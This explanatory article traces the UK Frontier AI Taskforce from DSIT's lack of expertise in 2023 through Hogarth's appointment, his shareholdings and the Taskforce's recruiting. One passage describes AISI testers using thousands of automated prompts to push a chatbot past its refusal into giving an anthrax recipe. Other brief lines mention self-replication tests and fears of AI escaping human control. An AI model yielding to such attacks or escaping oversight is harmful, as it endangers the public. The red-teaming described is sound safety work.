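# The UK Frontier AI Taskforce: how Britain hired AI researchers into government in 2023, and what became of the institute they built

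## The British government and frontier AI before June 2023

The Frontier AI Taskforce was a small unit inside the British government that tested the most advanced AI systems for dangers. Ministers announced it in the spring of 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce, with £100 million and a broad brief to help Britain build and use AI. They renamed it on 7 September 2023, as its work turned towards risk. In November it became the AI Safety Institute, which was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025 (AISI, under either name). Governments often pay for outside research, but this one hired AI researchers onto its own staff, competing for them with the companies whose products they would test.

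### Frontier AI and evaluations

"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. They are a type of foundation model, a system that learns from huge volumes of text, images, video or audio and can perform many different tasks. Familiar examples in 2023 were ChatGPT and Google's Bard. Only a handful of companies, known as frontier labs, train frontier models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

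Developers do not choose each of a model's abilities, so they find out what it has learned largely by trying it after training. Structured tests, called evaluations, are therefore the main way to learn whether a new model could help somebody do serious harm. Some evaluations measure what a model can do. AISI's testers, for instance, have set models a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours.

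Other evaluations measure safeguards, the protections developers build in so that a model refuses harmful requests. A New York Times report that The Indian Express carried in May 2026 describes one such session in a government building on Parliament Square. Four AISI experts asked a chatbot for the ingredients of an anthrax weapon, and it refused. They then used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts, until it produced a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe. This kind of persistence is needed to distinguish a model that reliably withholds dangerous knowledge from one that reveals it after a few thousand requests.

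In early 2023 most of the people who could run such tests worked for the companies that made the models. In its first progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) argued that a neutral third party had to develop the evaluations, because otherwise AI companies would be "marking their own homework". ARC Evals, a private non-profit with no duty to the public, had already worked with OpenAI and Anthropic before some releases, examining whether their systems could copy themselves and adapt without human help. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) therefore slightly overstates the case when it says that, before the British effort, such testing was possible only inside companies that had a market incentive to press on whatever the tests found.

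Governments also have secret information that companies lack, and testers need it to check whether a model gives away nuclear secrets or classified details of a bioweapon. Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, made a further argument to TIME, that a body representing the public should make the pivotal decisions about this technology. She saw governments as the only legitimate source of those decisions. Her argument extends beyond testing, since a tester can find a fault in a model without having the power to make the company fix it or hold back the release.

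### A new department with one frontier researcher

The Taskforce sat inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which was only a few months old. Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, had created the department on 7 February 2023 to make Britain a "science and technology superpower" by 2030 (UK government, *Making government deliver for the British people*, 2023). Dunlop (2026) wrote in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, a comment for the Institute for Government think tank, that grouping science, innovation and technology in one department made sense, though DSIT struggled at first to gain influence in Whitehall. In July 2026 a new Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, broke up DSIT and moved AISI to the Cabinet Office.

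DSIT mainly funded science and set policy, and did very little science itself. The National Audit Office's *Departmental Overview 2022-23* (2023) lists getting more from public research spending and raising private investment in research among the department's first priorities. Most of DSIT's money has gone to other organisations. In 2024-25, about £10 billion of its £14.2 billion passed through UK Research and Innovation, the state's research funder, according to the National Audit Office's *Department for Science, Innovation & Technology 2024-25*.

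Ian Hogarth, the technology investor whom ministers appointed to chair the Taskforce in June 2023, wrote in the progress report that when he arrived, DSIT employed roughly 1,500 civil servants and one frontier AI researcher, who had three years of experience. The researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, had paused his PhD to join in April after Michelle Donelan, the Secretary of State, recruited him. According to his profile at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, he had earned a computer science degree at Waterloo and a master's in AI at Montreal, done research at the Mila institute there, and worked as a software engineer at San Francisco start-ups before starting his doctorate at Cambridge. In government he was Senior Policy Adviser to the Secretary of State and had no laboratory.

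His start date is less certain than Hogarth's account suggests. UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (August 2024) reported that he had spent two years advising the department and its predecessor, and he also wrote of two years himself, but only sixteen months had passed since April 2023. He may have advised before he set the PhD aside, but neither account confirms this.

Hogarth's count deserves some caution. He is the only source for it, and a low number suited him because he later measured the Taskforce's progress from it. The figure of 1,500 for the department's staff is also rough. The National Audit Office gives 2,576 full-time equivalent staff for 2023-24, though the department may have grown during the year or the two figures may cover different staff. Hogarth also counted only one department, while GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, has had senior AI staff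 of its own, and Downing Street had a data science team. Still, even with five frontier researchers instead of one, DSIT could not have tested a new OpenAI model in the spring of 2023.

Ordinary civil-service hiring was unlikely to change that quickly. Each post has a grade, from administrative officer to the senior civil service, and each grade has a salary band. Departments must normally fill posts on merit through fair and open competition, with an advertisement, a sift, interviews against set criteria and often security vetting, which can take months. Civil Service World's *DSIT staff numbers increase by more than half as GDS moves in* (2025) puts the average annual cost of a DSIT employee in June 2024 at £73,500, including the employer's pension and national insurance contributions, so the average salary was lower. The civil service pays more for seniority and responsibility, while AI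 companies pay for a scarce skill that people in their twenties may already have in full. In 2026 the head of AISI's red team, which attacks models' safeguards, was 25. Jade Leung took a big pay cut when she left OpenAI for the institute in October 2023, according to Perrigo's TIME profile, *Jade Leung* (2024). Researchers who move between government and the labs also face rules that most officials seldom think about, on conflicts of interest while they serve and on the jobs they may take afterwards.

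### Spring 2023

Ministers' first move on AI that spring was to decide against new law. In mid-March, as Computer Weekly reported, they accepted in full the advice of Patrick Vallance, the outgoing chief scientific adviser, who favoured a "light touch" in regulating new technologies. The AI white paper followed on 29 March. In the accompanying press release, the UK government's *UK unveils world leading approach to innovation*, ministers promised to avoid "heavy-handed legislation" and to create no single AI regulator. Existing bodies such as the Health and Safety Executive and the Competition and Markets Authority would apply five principles, each in its own field:

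- safety, security and robustness
- transparency and explainability
- fairness
- accountability and governance
- contestability and redress (people's means of disputing a harmful decision)

A law requiring regulators to consider the principles might come later, "when parliamentary time allows". The government also provided £2 million for a sandbox, a trial environment in which companies could test products against the rules before selling them. Clark (2023), in *In high-stakes AI regulation race, UK stresses innovation over EU’s prescription*, was not surprised by any of this, because ministers had presented themselves as light-touch regulators since Brexit. The European Union was then preparing a dedicated AI law.

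The white paper planned to regulate AI according to how it was used, so a hiring tool would fall to the equality regulator and a factory robot to the safety inspectors. No particular regulator was responsible for a frontier model before it was put to use, and the dangers that later occupied the Taskforce, such as help with a bioweapon or a cyberattack, come from a model's general abilities. The white paper also assumed that regulators would know enough to apply the principles. Sue Daley of techUK, the industry's trade body, welcomed the document but also urged ministers to build "regulatory capacity, expertise, and coordination".

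Ministers announced the Taskforce in March 2023 in the Integrated Review Refresh, an update of Britain's foreign and security policy, and included it in that month's Budget. On 24 April, the UK government announced the funding in *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*. Sunak and Donelan modelled the unit on the Vaccine Taskforce of the COVID-19 pandemic. It would report directly to them and have an expert chair, whom they would name that summer. Until then, Matt Clifford, chair of the state's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, would advise on setting it up.

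The April announcement had three loosely connected aims. Ministers wanted "sovereign" national capability in foundation models, so that Britain would not simply buy what others made. They wanted public services to use the technology, with faster diagnosis in hospitals and less paperwork for teachers, and they expected the first pilots within six months. They also wanted Britain to be a leader in AI safety. The spending plan leaned towards the first two aims, with the Taskforce investing the £100 million in foundation model infrastructure and public-service procurement. The Taskforce would also help direct a separate sum of around £900 million from the Budget for a new supercomputer and a shared pool of computing power for AI research.

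Donelan said the Taskforce would put safety and reliability first because the public and business needed enough trust to adopt AI with confidence, which made safety a condition of growth. In the April plan that funded the Taskforce, ministers spoke of bringing "government and industry experts" together. They gave no sign that they meant to test the labs' models for dangers or recruit a research team to do it, which became much of what the Taskforce was known for.

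On 24 May 2023, Sunak met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic at 10 Downing Street. According to their joint statement, published by the UK government as *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), they discussed risks ranging from disinformation and national security to "existential threats", along with voluntary steps the labs were considering. The three CEOs agreed to work closely with the Taskforce. Silicon UK's *Downing Street Acknowledges ‘Existential’ Risk Of AI* reported that Sunak had never before acknowledged such a threat in public.

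TIME later reconstructed the meeting with help from people familiar with it. It reported that the conversation began politely, with opportunities for the British economy, and that Sunak surprised his visitors by saying he wanted to talk about risks. TIME also reported that he secured a promise of early access to the labs' models that day. The joint statement does not mention this promise, which Sunak made public in June. Speaking to the New York Times three years later, he mainly recalled what the visitors had told him about speed: "The pace of development was surprising even to them." If he remembered correctly, the heads of the companies causing the problem were telling the Prime Minister how urgent it was at a time when the responsible department had one frontier researcher who could tell him whether they were right.

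### Could a government understand the technology?

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, told the American television programme *Meet the Press* on 14 May 2023, ten days before the Downing Street meeting, that he would rather have companies than governments define reasonable boundaries for AI. "There's no one in the government who could get it right", Futurism quotes him as saying. He was talking about regulation in general, not about Britain. According to Hetzner (2023), he worried that early rules are always too restrictive, and he wanted the main companies to agree not to race to the bottom. Semafor contrasted him with Altman and with Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, who was arguing that governments should regulate AI and take care to do it properly.

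Schmidt had made a milder version of the argument in April. Fortune (2023) quotes him predicting a "clumsy" government response because very few people in government understood AI. A government can address that by hiring. On *Meet the Press* he went further and said that nobody outside the industry could understand what was possible. If he was right, hiring helps only when the recruits come from the industry, and perhaps only for a while, since their knowledge of what the labs are doing starts to go out of date once they leave.

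The Taskforce replied in September, in its first progress report. Hogarth quoted Schmidt's remark as a fair picture of "state capacity" in frontier AI, meaning a government's ability to understand and test these systems without relying on the companies' word. He then wrote that "this cannot be true" if society was to cope with the pace of progress. This is an odd rebuttal, because a claim can be true even if its truth would be dangerous, and Hogarth's own figures for DSIT tend to support Schmidt. It works better as a statement of intent, since Hogarth accepted that governments lacked the expertise but refused to treat the lack as permanent. He also quoted Altman's complaint about the public sector's "lack of will" to lead on innovation, and answered that the Taskforce had plenty of will.

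Schmidt doubted that officials could write good rules for AI, while Hogarth wanted officials who could test it. The government Hogarth worked for had announced in March that it did not intend to write new rules for the time being. A minister could have agreed with both men by letting companies set their own limits and employing people who could check whether those limits held. British policy was close to this at the end of May 2023, but the government had not yet hired people to do the checking.

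## Ian Hogarth's appointment and powers as outside chair

Ministers named Ian Hogarth as chair of the Taskforce on 18 June 2023, less than four weeks after the Downing Street meeting. He had made his career starting and investing in technology companies. Two months before his appointment, he had argued in a national newspaper that governments should slow some technology companies down.

### Background and the Financial Times essay

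Hogarth studied engineering at Cambridge, where he specialised in computer vision and in 2005 built a system that learned to label images of breast-cancer biopsies. He then co-founded Songkick, a service for finding concerts. Warner Music bought it in 2017, according to *Tech entrepreneur Hogarth to head UK's AI taskforce* (Reuters, in The Financial Express, 2023). From 2014 he backed more than 50 AI start-ups in Europe and the United States, and in 2021 he launched a venture capital fund, Plural. He had also written the annual *State of AI* report since 2018 with another investor, Nathan Benaich. By 2023 he knew the labs and their founders well, but his own engineering work was nearly twenty years old, and he would need other people to run the tests.

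*We must slow down the race to God-like AI* (Hogarth, 2023), published in the Financial Times that April, described a contest among a few companies to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do any task a human can and produce new scientific knowledge. Hogarth preferred to call it "God-like AI" and feared it could escape human control and even destroy humanity. He wrote that the leading companies openly aimed at AGI and were approaching it faster than anyone had expected, without knowing how to make it safe. For the 2021 *State of AI* report, he and Benaich had counted fewer than 100 people at the main labs working on alignment, the problem of giving an AI system goals that match human values. They made up about 2 per cent of DeepMind's staff and 7 per cent of OpenAI's. Many people at the frontier admitted to him privately that they had no way to slow down together.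 Outsiders could not check the danger because only the companies could use the models as they were before being trained to refuse harmful requests.

His main proposal was "The Island", a heavily guarded facility, cut off from outside networks, where experts would do all research aimed at God-like AI. Governments would ban such research everywhere else, and a system could be released for commercial use only once its makers had proved it safe. He cited Cern as a precedent, the European particle physics laboratory that governments run together without a profit motive. He had also signed an open letter asking labs to pause work on models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. He advised politicians to start by questioning the heads of the labs under oath, asking for every security problem the labs had found in testing, and bringing in independent experts to cross-examine them.

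Hogarth also reported objections to his view. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, called people with these fears "doomers". The Distributed AI Research Institute, founded by the researcher Timnit Gebru, called talk of existential danger "hype" that helped companies attract money, and wanted regulators to deal with transparency and exploitative labour. Hogarth answered that the field was rich enough to tackle present and future harms together. The whole field may be able to do both, but a small government unit has to choose what its first few researchers will test, and the Taskforce chose to test frontier AI.

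Ministers hired Hogarth without adopting his programme. They had ruled out new AI law in March and did not reconsider when they appointed him, so the Taskforce had no prospect of building the Island. Its testing came closest to his modest advice, but the labs would cooperate voluntarily and nobody would be under oath.

### The Vaccine Taskforce as a model

The UK government's press release *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce* gave Hogarth's commercial experience and his connections across the AI sector as reasons for choosing him. Ministers also gave priority to safety research in preparation for an autumn summit, whereas the taskforce's brief in April had focused more on public services and growth. They promised him the same "agility and delegated authority" as the Vaccine Taskforce.

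Kate Bingham, a partner in a biotechnology investment firm, had chaired that earlier unit unpaid from May to December 2020. In *First Witness Statement of Dame Catherine Bingham*, Bingham (2025) told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that the civil servants who first ran the project had little expertise in the pharmaceutical industry and no close relationships with vaccine companies. DSIT was in roughly the same position on frontier AI three years later. She understood that Boris Johnson, then Prime Minister, had largely chosen her himself from a list reviewed by officials, without an open selection. Before accepting, she asked for a clear mandate with a direct line to him, a place inside the business department with fast decisions, a dedicated budget, a six-month term and the right to approve all communications in advance.

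Like Bingham, Hogarth was an outside investor whose taskforce sat within a government department and who reported to the Prime Minister. Bingham worked full time and left after about seven months, while Hogarth kept his job at Plural and served a first term of eighteen months, which was renewed twice, to December 2025. By the last term the post took ten days a year, according to a list of appointments that a minister gave to Parliament (Murray, 2025, *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*). He presumably gave it far more time in the summer of 2023, when the Taskforce had hardly any staff. The New York Times still described him as chair in May 2026, so ministers may have extended the post again.

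The two chairs also had very different things to offer companies. Bingham could promise a vaccine maker a large order before anyone knew whether the product worked. Hogarth wanted the labs to open their unreleased models to testers who might find something embarrassing, and £100 million was too little to persuade them. He had to rely on their goodwill, the value of free expert testing and their wish to stay on good terms with the British government. It was also harder to say when his work would be finished. Bingham's team was working towards a safe vaccine that the regulator had approved, and she wrote seven goals for the year, with a page of measurable targets behind each. In 2026 ministers created another AI taskforce under Patrick Vallance, who had set up the vaccine unit as chief scientific adviser. British Progress' *The new AI taskforce should have one mission* reports that they again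 meant to use the Vaccine Taskforce as the model.

### What the chair could and could not do

Hogarth's position was a direct ministerial appointment. DSIT (2024) defines this as an appointment by a minister to an office with no basis in statute, usually short-term and advisory. Ministers can make such appointments without the open competition that civil-service posts normally require. The chair had no legal powers, and ministers could have abolished the post as easily as they created it.

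Hogarth reported jointly to the Prime Minister and the Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, according to a background note to the Frontier AI Taskforce's first progress report. Most officials reach a minister only through several layers of managers, so this gave him a way around slow decisions. Bingham's experience suggests that a chair seldom uses a direct line to the Prime Minister. She had little interaction with Johnson and spoke mostly to the Business Secretary, whom she updated most weeks. The line may matter mainly because officials who know that a chair can call Downing Street have a reason to answer quickly.

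Hogarth did not control the Taskforce's money. The Permanent Secretary, DSIT's most senior civil servant, remained the Accounting Officer, the official who answers personally to Parliament for how a department spends. An Accounting Officer who thinks a payment is improper or poor value must refuse it unless a minister instructs them in writing to make it, and even a chair with the Prime Minister's support could not bypass that check. The Taskforce's spending went through DSIT's ordinary accounts and Treasury controls, which also required the Treasury's consent for some kinds of spending. The Vaccine Taskforce had worked similarly. A committee of ministers made its large spending decisions and officials made the smaller ones, while its chair, Kate Bingham, set the strategy and built the team.

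DSIT ministers answered to Parliament for the Taskforce. They reported on its progress in a statement that Parliament published in September 2023, twelve weeks after Hogarth's appointment. Peers could question Hogarth directly, and did that month, but a minister was responsible if something went wrong.

Hogarth and his recruits came under DSIT's normal policy on conflicts of interest. When they left, they would also be subject to the business appointment rules, which let the government delay a person's next job or attach conditions to it. These rules matter a good deal for researchers whose most likely next employer is a frontier lab. Former ministers face a similar review, as Sunak did before he became a senior adviser to Anthropic. The UK government's *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* records one meeting with the company during his time in office, the Downing Street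 roundtable of May 2023. The reviewers found no suggestion that he had taken any decision in expectation of the job.

In practice, Hogarth could set the Taskforce's direction, choose its partners, and approach researchers and the heads of labs with the Prime Minister's backing. He could not approve a contract alone, exempt a recruit from the rules, make a company hand over a model or delay its release. The "delegated authority" that ministers advertised in June was therefore mostly influence. By September he was writing that the unit "plays by the same rules as the rest of government".

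### Ollie Ilott and the advisory board

A chair in that position needs an official who can turn their wishes into job offers, contracts and business cases. Bingham had Nick Elliott, a former soldier who came from defence procurement. She chose the industry experts, while he built the Whitehall team and made sure everything was legally and procedurally correct. Hogarth had Ollie Ilott, whom the Taskforce announced as its director in September.

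Ilott came from Downing Street, where he had run the Prime Minister's domestic private office, the small group of officials who manage what reaches the Prime Minister and pass on his decisions. Before that he had led teams working on Brexit negotiations and legislation, then the Cabinet Office's COVID strategy team in the first year of the pandemic. He knew how to get a decision out of several departments at once and knew the people around Sunak personally. Hogarth, who joked in the progress report that he was still learning to "speak 'civil service'", credited him with "General Groves" energy, after the army engineer who ran the Manhattan Project while physicists designed the bomb. The comparison describes the division of labour well, though most of the published evidence for Ilott's importance is Hogarth's own praise.

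The arrangement differed from the vaccine one in timing and rank. The Cabinet Secretary appointed Elliott alongside Bingham as a director general, while the Taskforce announced Ilott nearly three months into Hogarth's term as a director, one grade lower. Ilott's recent job working with the Prime Minister probably made up for his lower rank, at least while Sunak was in office.

The same progress report listed seven members of an advisory board. Two were AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano. Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, had helped develop deep learning, the method behind current AI models, and had signed the pause letter. Christiano had led OpenAI's work on aligning language models before co-founding the Alignment Research Center (ARC). Three members came from national security: Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ; Matt Collins, the deputy national security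 adviser for intelligence, defence and security; and Alex van Someren, the government's chief scientific adviser for national security and a former venture capitalist. Helen Stokes-Lampard, a practising GP who chaired the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges, could speak about AI in everyday medicine. Matt Clifford, who was also helping prepare the summit, became vice-chair.

The board had no authority over staff or money, but it brought together AI researchers and security officials, neither of whom had all the expertise the tests needed. AI researchers can work out how to draw dangerous knowledge from a model, but they may not recognise which details would help a weapons programme or a hostile state. Security officials can recognise those details because they have access to secret information.

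Of the first seven members, Bengio and Christiano both took catastrophic risk seriously, and no AI researcher represented Gebru's side of the argument. The Trades Union Congress launched its own AI taskforce that week to campaign for new laws protecting workers, according to Computer Weekly's *Government AI taskforce appoints new advisory board members*. Christiano also had a connection to one of the Taskforce's partners, the evaluations team at ARC. Such overlaps were hard to avoid because so few people understood frontier testing in 2023.

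### Hogarth's shares in AI companies

The financial overlap drew the most attention, and Hogarth had disclosed the main part of it before he took the job. In his April essay he called himself a small shareholder in Anthropic. He praised its spending on alignment but thought it was caught in the same race as its rivals, and wrote that he could no longer invest in companies that contributed to that race.

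When ministers announced Hogarth's appointment, they added a note that he had agreed to sell personal holdings in companies building foundation models or safety tools for those models. They did not name the companies. They also wrote that measures to deal with each conflict of interest were being put in place "with effect from the start of his role".

On 12 September Hogarth gave evidence on large language models to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee. The committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) lists the head of public policy at Stability AI, a London company known for its image generator, on the same panel. Hogarth held shares in that company too. Ten days later the committee's chair, Baroness Stowell, wrote to DSIT asking how it was handling his interests. Munby (2023), the Permanent Secretary, replied on 19 October that she had reviewed his direct and indirect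 holdings in detail and that they had both signed a statement of the agreed measures. She declined to publish the statement because it was commercially sensitive. The work was still unfinished four months into his job, since she wrote that they "are putting in place" a suitable measure for each holding.

DSIT first published a register of his interests, *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (2024), on 18 October 2024, sixteen months after his appointment. The updated version (2025) names four investments that fell directly within the Taskforce's work: Anthropic, Stability AI, Conjecture (an AI safety company) and Lakera (which sells security tools for AI systems). He had sold his holdings in Anthropic, Conjecture and Lakera, along with his stake in Faculty, an AI company that DSIT did not consider in scope. He kept his Stability AI shares under an arrangement that gave him no personal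 gain from them. He also agreed to stay out of purchasing decisions involving companies in which he had an interest, and not to share what he learned in government with his outside businesses.

Under an unusual rule, Hogarth received what the shares were worth in June 2023, when he became chair, whatever their value on the day he sold. If a holding was worth £10,000 in June and £15,000 by the time he found a buyer, he got £10,000. He therefore could not profit from anything the Taskforce did, or anything he learned there, while the sales went through. Shares in private companies can take months to sell, so the rule gives some reassurance about the slow start.

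Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the beginning of 2023. By May 2026, according to the New York Times report carried by The Indian Express, it could soon be worth $900 billion, about 225 times as much. Hogarth's shares would have risen by less, because a company issues new shares when it raises money, which makes each existing share a smaller part of the whole. The register does not give the size of his stake, but even a small one would probably have made him a great deal of money. "I've got a mortgage, so it wasn't a trivial decision at all", he told the newspaper, and he called the choice to sell expensive but right. He had to sell because he would otherwise have had a fortune invested in a company whose models his staff were testing.

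The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee (2024) remained uneasy. Its report on large language models had separate passages on conflicts of interest and on regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to steer the officials meant to oversee it. According to the law firm Wiggin's summary, the committee said the government had to address both as it brought more private-sector expertise into policymaking. Ministers replied in May 2024 that AISI required everyone who joined its research unit to declare any conflicts, Computer Weekly reported.

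DSIT kept Hogarth's declaration private for more than a year, so nobody outside the department could judge whether the remedy was adequate. Munby may have had a good reason to withhold it in October 2023, because a seller is in a weak position when everybody knows his deadline and price. That reason would not have justified withholding the companies' names for long, and DSIT eventually published them.

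The critics' objection to his continuing work at Plural is harder to answer. Hogarth agreed to take no part in its decisions to buy or sell stakes in companies directly within the institute's scope, and to hold no direct economic interest in them, though he could remain a small passive investor through a fund. But someone who sees unreleased models learns roughly what AI will be able to do in a year, which helps in judging almost any technology company. His promise of confidentiality covered documents and facts, but the use of a general sense of where the technology is heading is hard to police. Bingham had accepted a comparable restriction, and her firm stopped trading vaccine shares for one of its funds until a year after she left. However, vaccine makers were a small and obvious group, whereas by 2023 AI affected much of what a technology fund might buy.

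The defence of Hogarth is that ministers could not have found someone with his knowledge who lacked his ties to the industry. Most people who understood the labs in 2023 had worked for them, invested in them or taken their money for research, and an official with no such ties would have had to trust much of what the companies said. None of the sources on his interests gives an example of his favouring a company. He had also given up his Anthropic stake on terms that cost him money, which makes it hard to argue that he took the post to enrich himself.

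DSIT later set out stricter terms for Clifford. When he became the Prime Minister's adviser on AI opportunities in January 2025, he agreed to make reasonable efforts to sell his stake in Faculty, with a review if he had not sold it within six months. He also agreed to stay out of investment decisions at his own firm until ten weeks after he left the role. DSIT's *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests* (2025) also lists Clifford, the advisory board's vice-chair, as an investor in a fund run by Plural, the chair's firm.

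Terms like these restrict what a person owns, but do less to restrict where that person works next. In September 2026 Clifford took a job at Anthropic and resigned as chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency. According to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*, nobody alleged that he had acted improperly. A select committee still wrote to the Secretary of State about the government's reported initial decision to let him hold both posts. In the letter, the UK Parliament's *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA*, the committee asked whether the government's checks were rigorous enough to catch such conflicts before it approves an appointment.

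## How the Taskforce hired researchers, June to October 2023

Hogarth started recruiting on 18 June 2023, the day ministers announced his appointment. He wrote on Twitter that he had £100 million to spend on AI safety and an international conference to prepare for, and asked AI specialists and safety researchers around the world to get in touch. They could do so through a short online form. For the next four and a half months, he and a few colleagues looked for people through this form, personal contacts and, towards the end, ordinary job adverts.

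### Open calls and personal contacts

Hogarth used a form to ask people how they thought they could help, rather than starting from a job description as departments normally do. The Taskforce could then decide whether it had a use for them. This suited a unit with one researcher and no settled research programme. The hiring is hard to judge from outside because Hogarth did not report how many people filled in the form or how many recruits came through it.

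On the day of the announcement, a forum member, ojorgensen (2023), shared the appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum in *UK Foundation Model Task Force*. Members of the effective altruism movement try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers, and many give high priority to preventing an AI catastrophe. The post recommended Hogarth as someone who seemed to take existential risks from AI seriously. Its writer had no connection with Hogarth or the Taskforce, so the post shows who was paying attention but little about whom Hogarth wanted to reach.

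Hogarth began the first round of hiring in July with Nitarshan Rajkumar, the researcher already at DSIT. In his third progress report, *AI Safety Institute* (2024), Hogarth recalled a potential recruit telling them that they might get some good people, but perhaps never "someone like Geoffrey Irving", who had led a safety team at Google DeepMind. Irving joined in early 2024. Researchers want colleagues they can learn from, so each well-known recruit makes the next one easier to persuade, but in July 2023 the Taskforce had almost no researchers to point to.

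Other people did some of the persuading. Hogarth visited AI companies and researchers in the San Francisco Bay Area that autumn, and reported what he had learned in the Frontier AI Taskforce's second progress report, published on 30 October. He wrote that researchers had been telling their networks to join, and that some people had spent "their goodwill with company leaders" to promote the Taskforce's work. The Taskforce could not have bought this help, but accepting it presumably left the unit owing a few favours in the industry it was about to test.

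Hogarth also used the progress reports to recruit. He compared them to the updates that start-ups send to investors, and in each one he invited readers to apply. The reports are the main source on the early hiring, but because he wrote them partly to attract more recruits, he dwelt on successes and left out anyone who turned him down.

By late October the Taskforce was also advertising on LinkedIn. Computer Weekly's *Frontier AI Taskforce starts recruitment drive* quoted from two adverts, one for a senior research engineer and one for a senior software engineer. The research engineer needed "excellent knowledge" of training, adjusting or evaluating current models. The software engineer would build tools for the team when good enough ones were not available off the shelf. Automated tests require a good deal of software, so the team needed engineers as well as professors.

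### Pay and the appeal to mission

Hogarth said the Taskforce's hardest challenge so far had been persuading leading researchers to join the government. He wrote that machine learning salaries had "ballooned" and that the labs also offered prestige and the chance to learn from the best people in the field. He said the Taskforce could compete on mission, though not on pay.

Hogarth could offer recruits public service on the first team inside a G7 government able to evaluate frontier models. In an interview for TIME's *Ian Hogarth*, at the Taskforce's offices in the same Westminster building as the Treasury, he called the Taskforce the most significant effort on AI safety by any country. He said he aimed to give researchers the same resources for safety work that they would have at Anthropic, DeepMind or OpenAI, including computing power and deep access to the companies' models. In September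 2023 much of this had yet to be delivered, and access to the models depended on the companies.

Hogarth gave no salaries in either of his 2023 reports. The nearest published figures are from November, when the new AI Safety Institute's first adverts offered between £85,000 and £135,000, according to The Stack's *Britain wants Talent*. The average civil servant in London then earned about £39,000. The Taskforce had probably offered similar salaries, since the same department was hiring for much the same work, but there is no direct evidence of its offers.

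DSIT used allowances to pay more than the civil service's salary bands permitted. For the post of Safeguard Analysis Lead, for example, it offered a base salary of £54,710 plus an allowance of between £50,290 and £80,290, for a total of £105,000 to £135,000.

The allowance seems not to have counted towards recruits' pensions, so they appear to have earned a pension on only about half of their pay. In spring 2024 DSIT advertised a post at £85,000 with an employer's pension contribution of £11,473. The civil service contributes about 27 per cent of salary on average, and £11,473 is 27 per cent of £42,495. That is the base salary in DSIT's *UX Engineer* (2024), an August advert for a job that also started at £85,000. The Stack's figures for the safeguards post fit the same pattern.

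Even £135,000 was far below what the labs could pay. The Stack cited a 2018 New York Times report that OpenAI was paying researchers more than $1 million. That figure probably applied to a few senior people, but it was also five years old by then. The government's maximum salary has risen little since, to £145,000 in 2026 for staff below the senior leaders, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

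Ellie O'Shea, a recruitment consultant at Trident Search, told The Stack that it was still realistic to expect people to move from the private sector. Government projects often last 12 to 18 months, which gives some security, and staff usually go through security clearance, which makes them more valuable to later employers. O'Shea also warned that technical people worry about missing out on the latest tools, so Hogarth's promises about computing and model access mattered for recruitment as well as for testing.

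The Taskforce recruited by appealing to its mission, an approach that works best on people who already believe in the mission. Researchers who saw frontier AI as mainly a commercial product with some ordinary faults had little reason to take a large pay cut to test whether it could help someone make a bioweapon. Whatever Hogarth intended, the low pay probably made the Taskforce's recruits more alike in outlook than a better-paying employer's would have been. Critics later objected to how similar their views were.

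### Contracts, secondments and part-time work

An undated copy of one of the LinkedIn job adverts, DSIT's *Senior Research Engineer (AI Safety Institute)*, contains wording that Computer Weekly quoted in October 2023, so its terms probably date from around then. Recruits had to work at least four days a week for at least six months. They had to spend part of each week at the Whitehall office and could work the rest from home. DSIT was also open to secondments, in which someone works for the government for a fixed period while still employed by another organisation.

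Six months is a short commitment for a government post, which made it easier for researchers to join. They could try the work and return to a university or company before the field had moved on too far. But the Taskforce might lose people soon after they had learned to run its tests. DSIT evidently came to want longer stays, since by spring 2024 it was asking for at least 12 months and by August it was offering 12 to 24.

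The August advert also lists four kinds of contract: a fixed term, a loan from elsewhere in government, a secondment, and "Temporary (not fair and open)", which means an appointment made outside the usual open competition. The Taskforce may have used similar routes in the summer of 2023, when it was recruiting through personal contacts and preparing for a summit, but Hogarth did not say which rules applied to his first recruits.

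The best-known early recruits had several different kinds of tie to the Taskforce:

| Name | Came from | Tie to the Taskforce | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nitarshan Rajkumar | University of Cambridge (PhD student) | Paused his doctorate to join DSIT in April 2023 | Advising the Secretary of State, early hiring |
| Yarin Gal | University of Oxford | Research Director, while keeping his post as associate professor | Leading research |
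| David Krueger | University of Cambridge | Temporary role before and just after the summit | Deciding what the research programme should cover |
| Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang | Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit | Secondment | Tests of AI's effects on society |
| Jade Leung | OpenAI | Left the company to join | Safety protocols and governance |
| Rumman Chowdhury | Humane Intelligence, a non-profit | Worked with the Taskforce while running her organisation | Safety infrastructure and effects on society |

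The Taskforce gained a senior scientist in Gal, who leads a machine learning group at Oxford and did not have to give up his career to join. Other researchers could tell from his involvement that the work would be serious. Hogarth did not report how many days a week Gal would spend in Whitehall. Krueger, an assistant professor who studies deep learning and alignment, had a narrower job. He helped the Taskforce choose its research questions before the summit and went back to academia after about six months, though those questions could still shape its work after he left.

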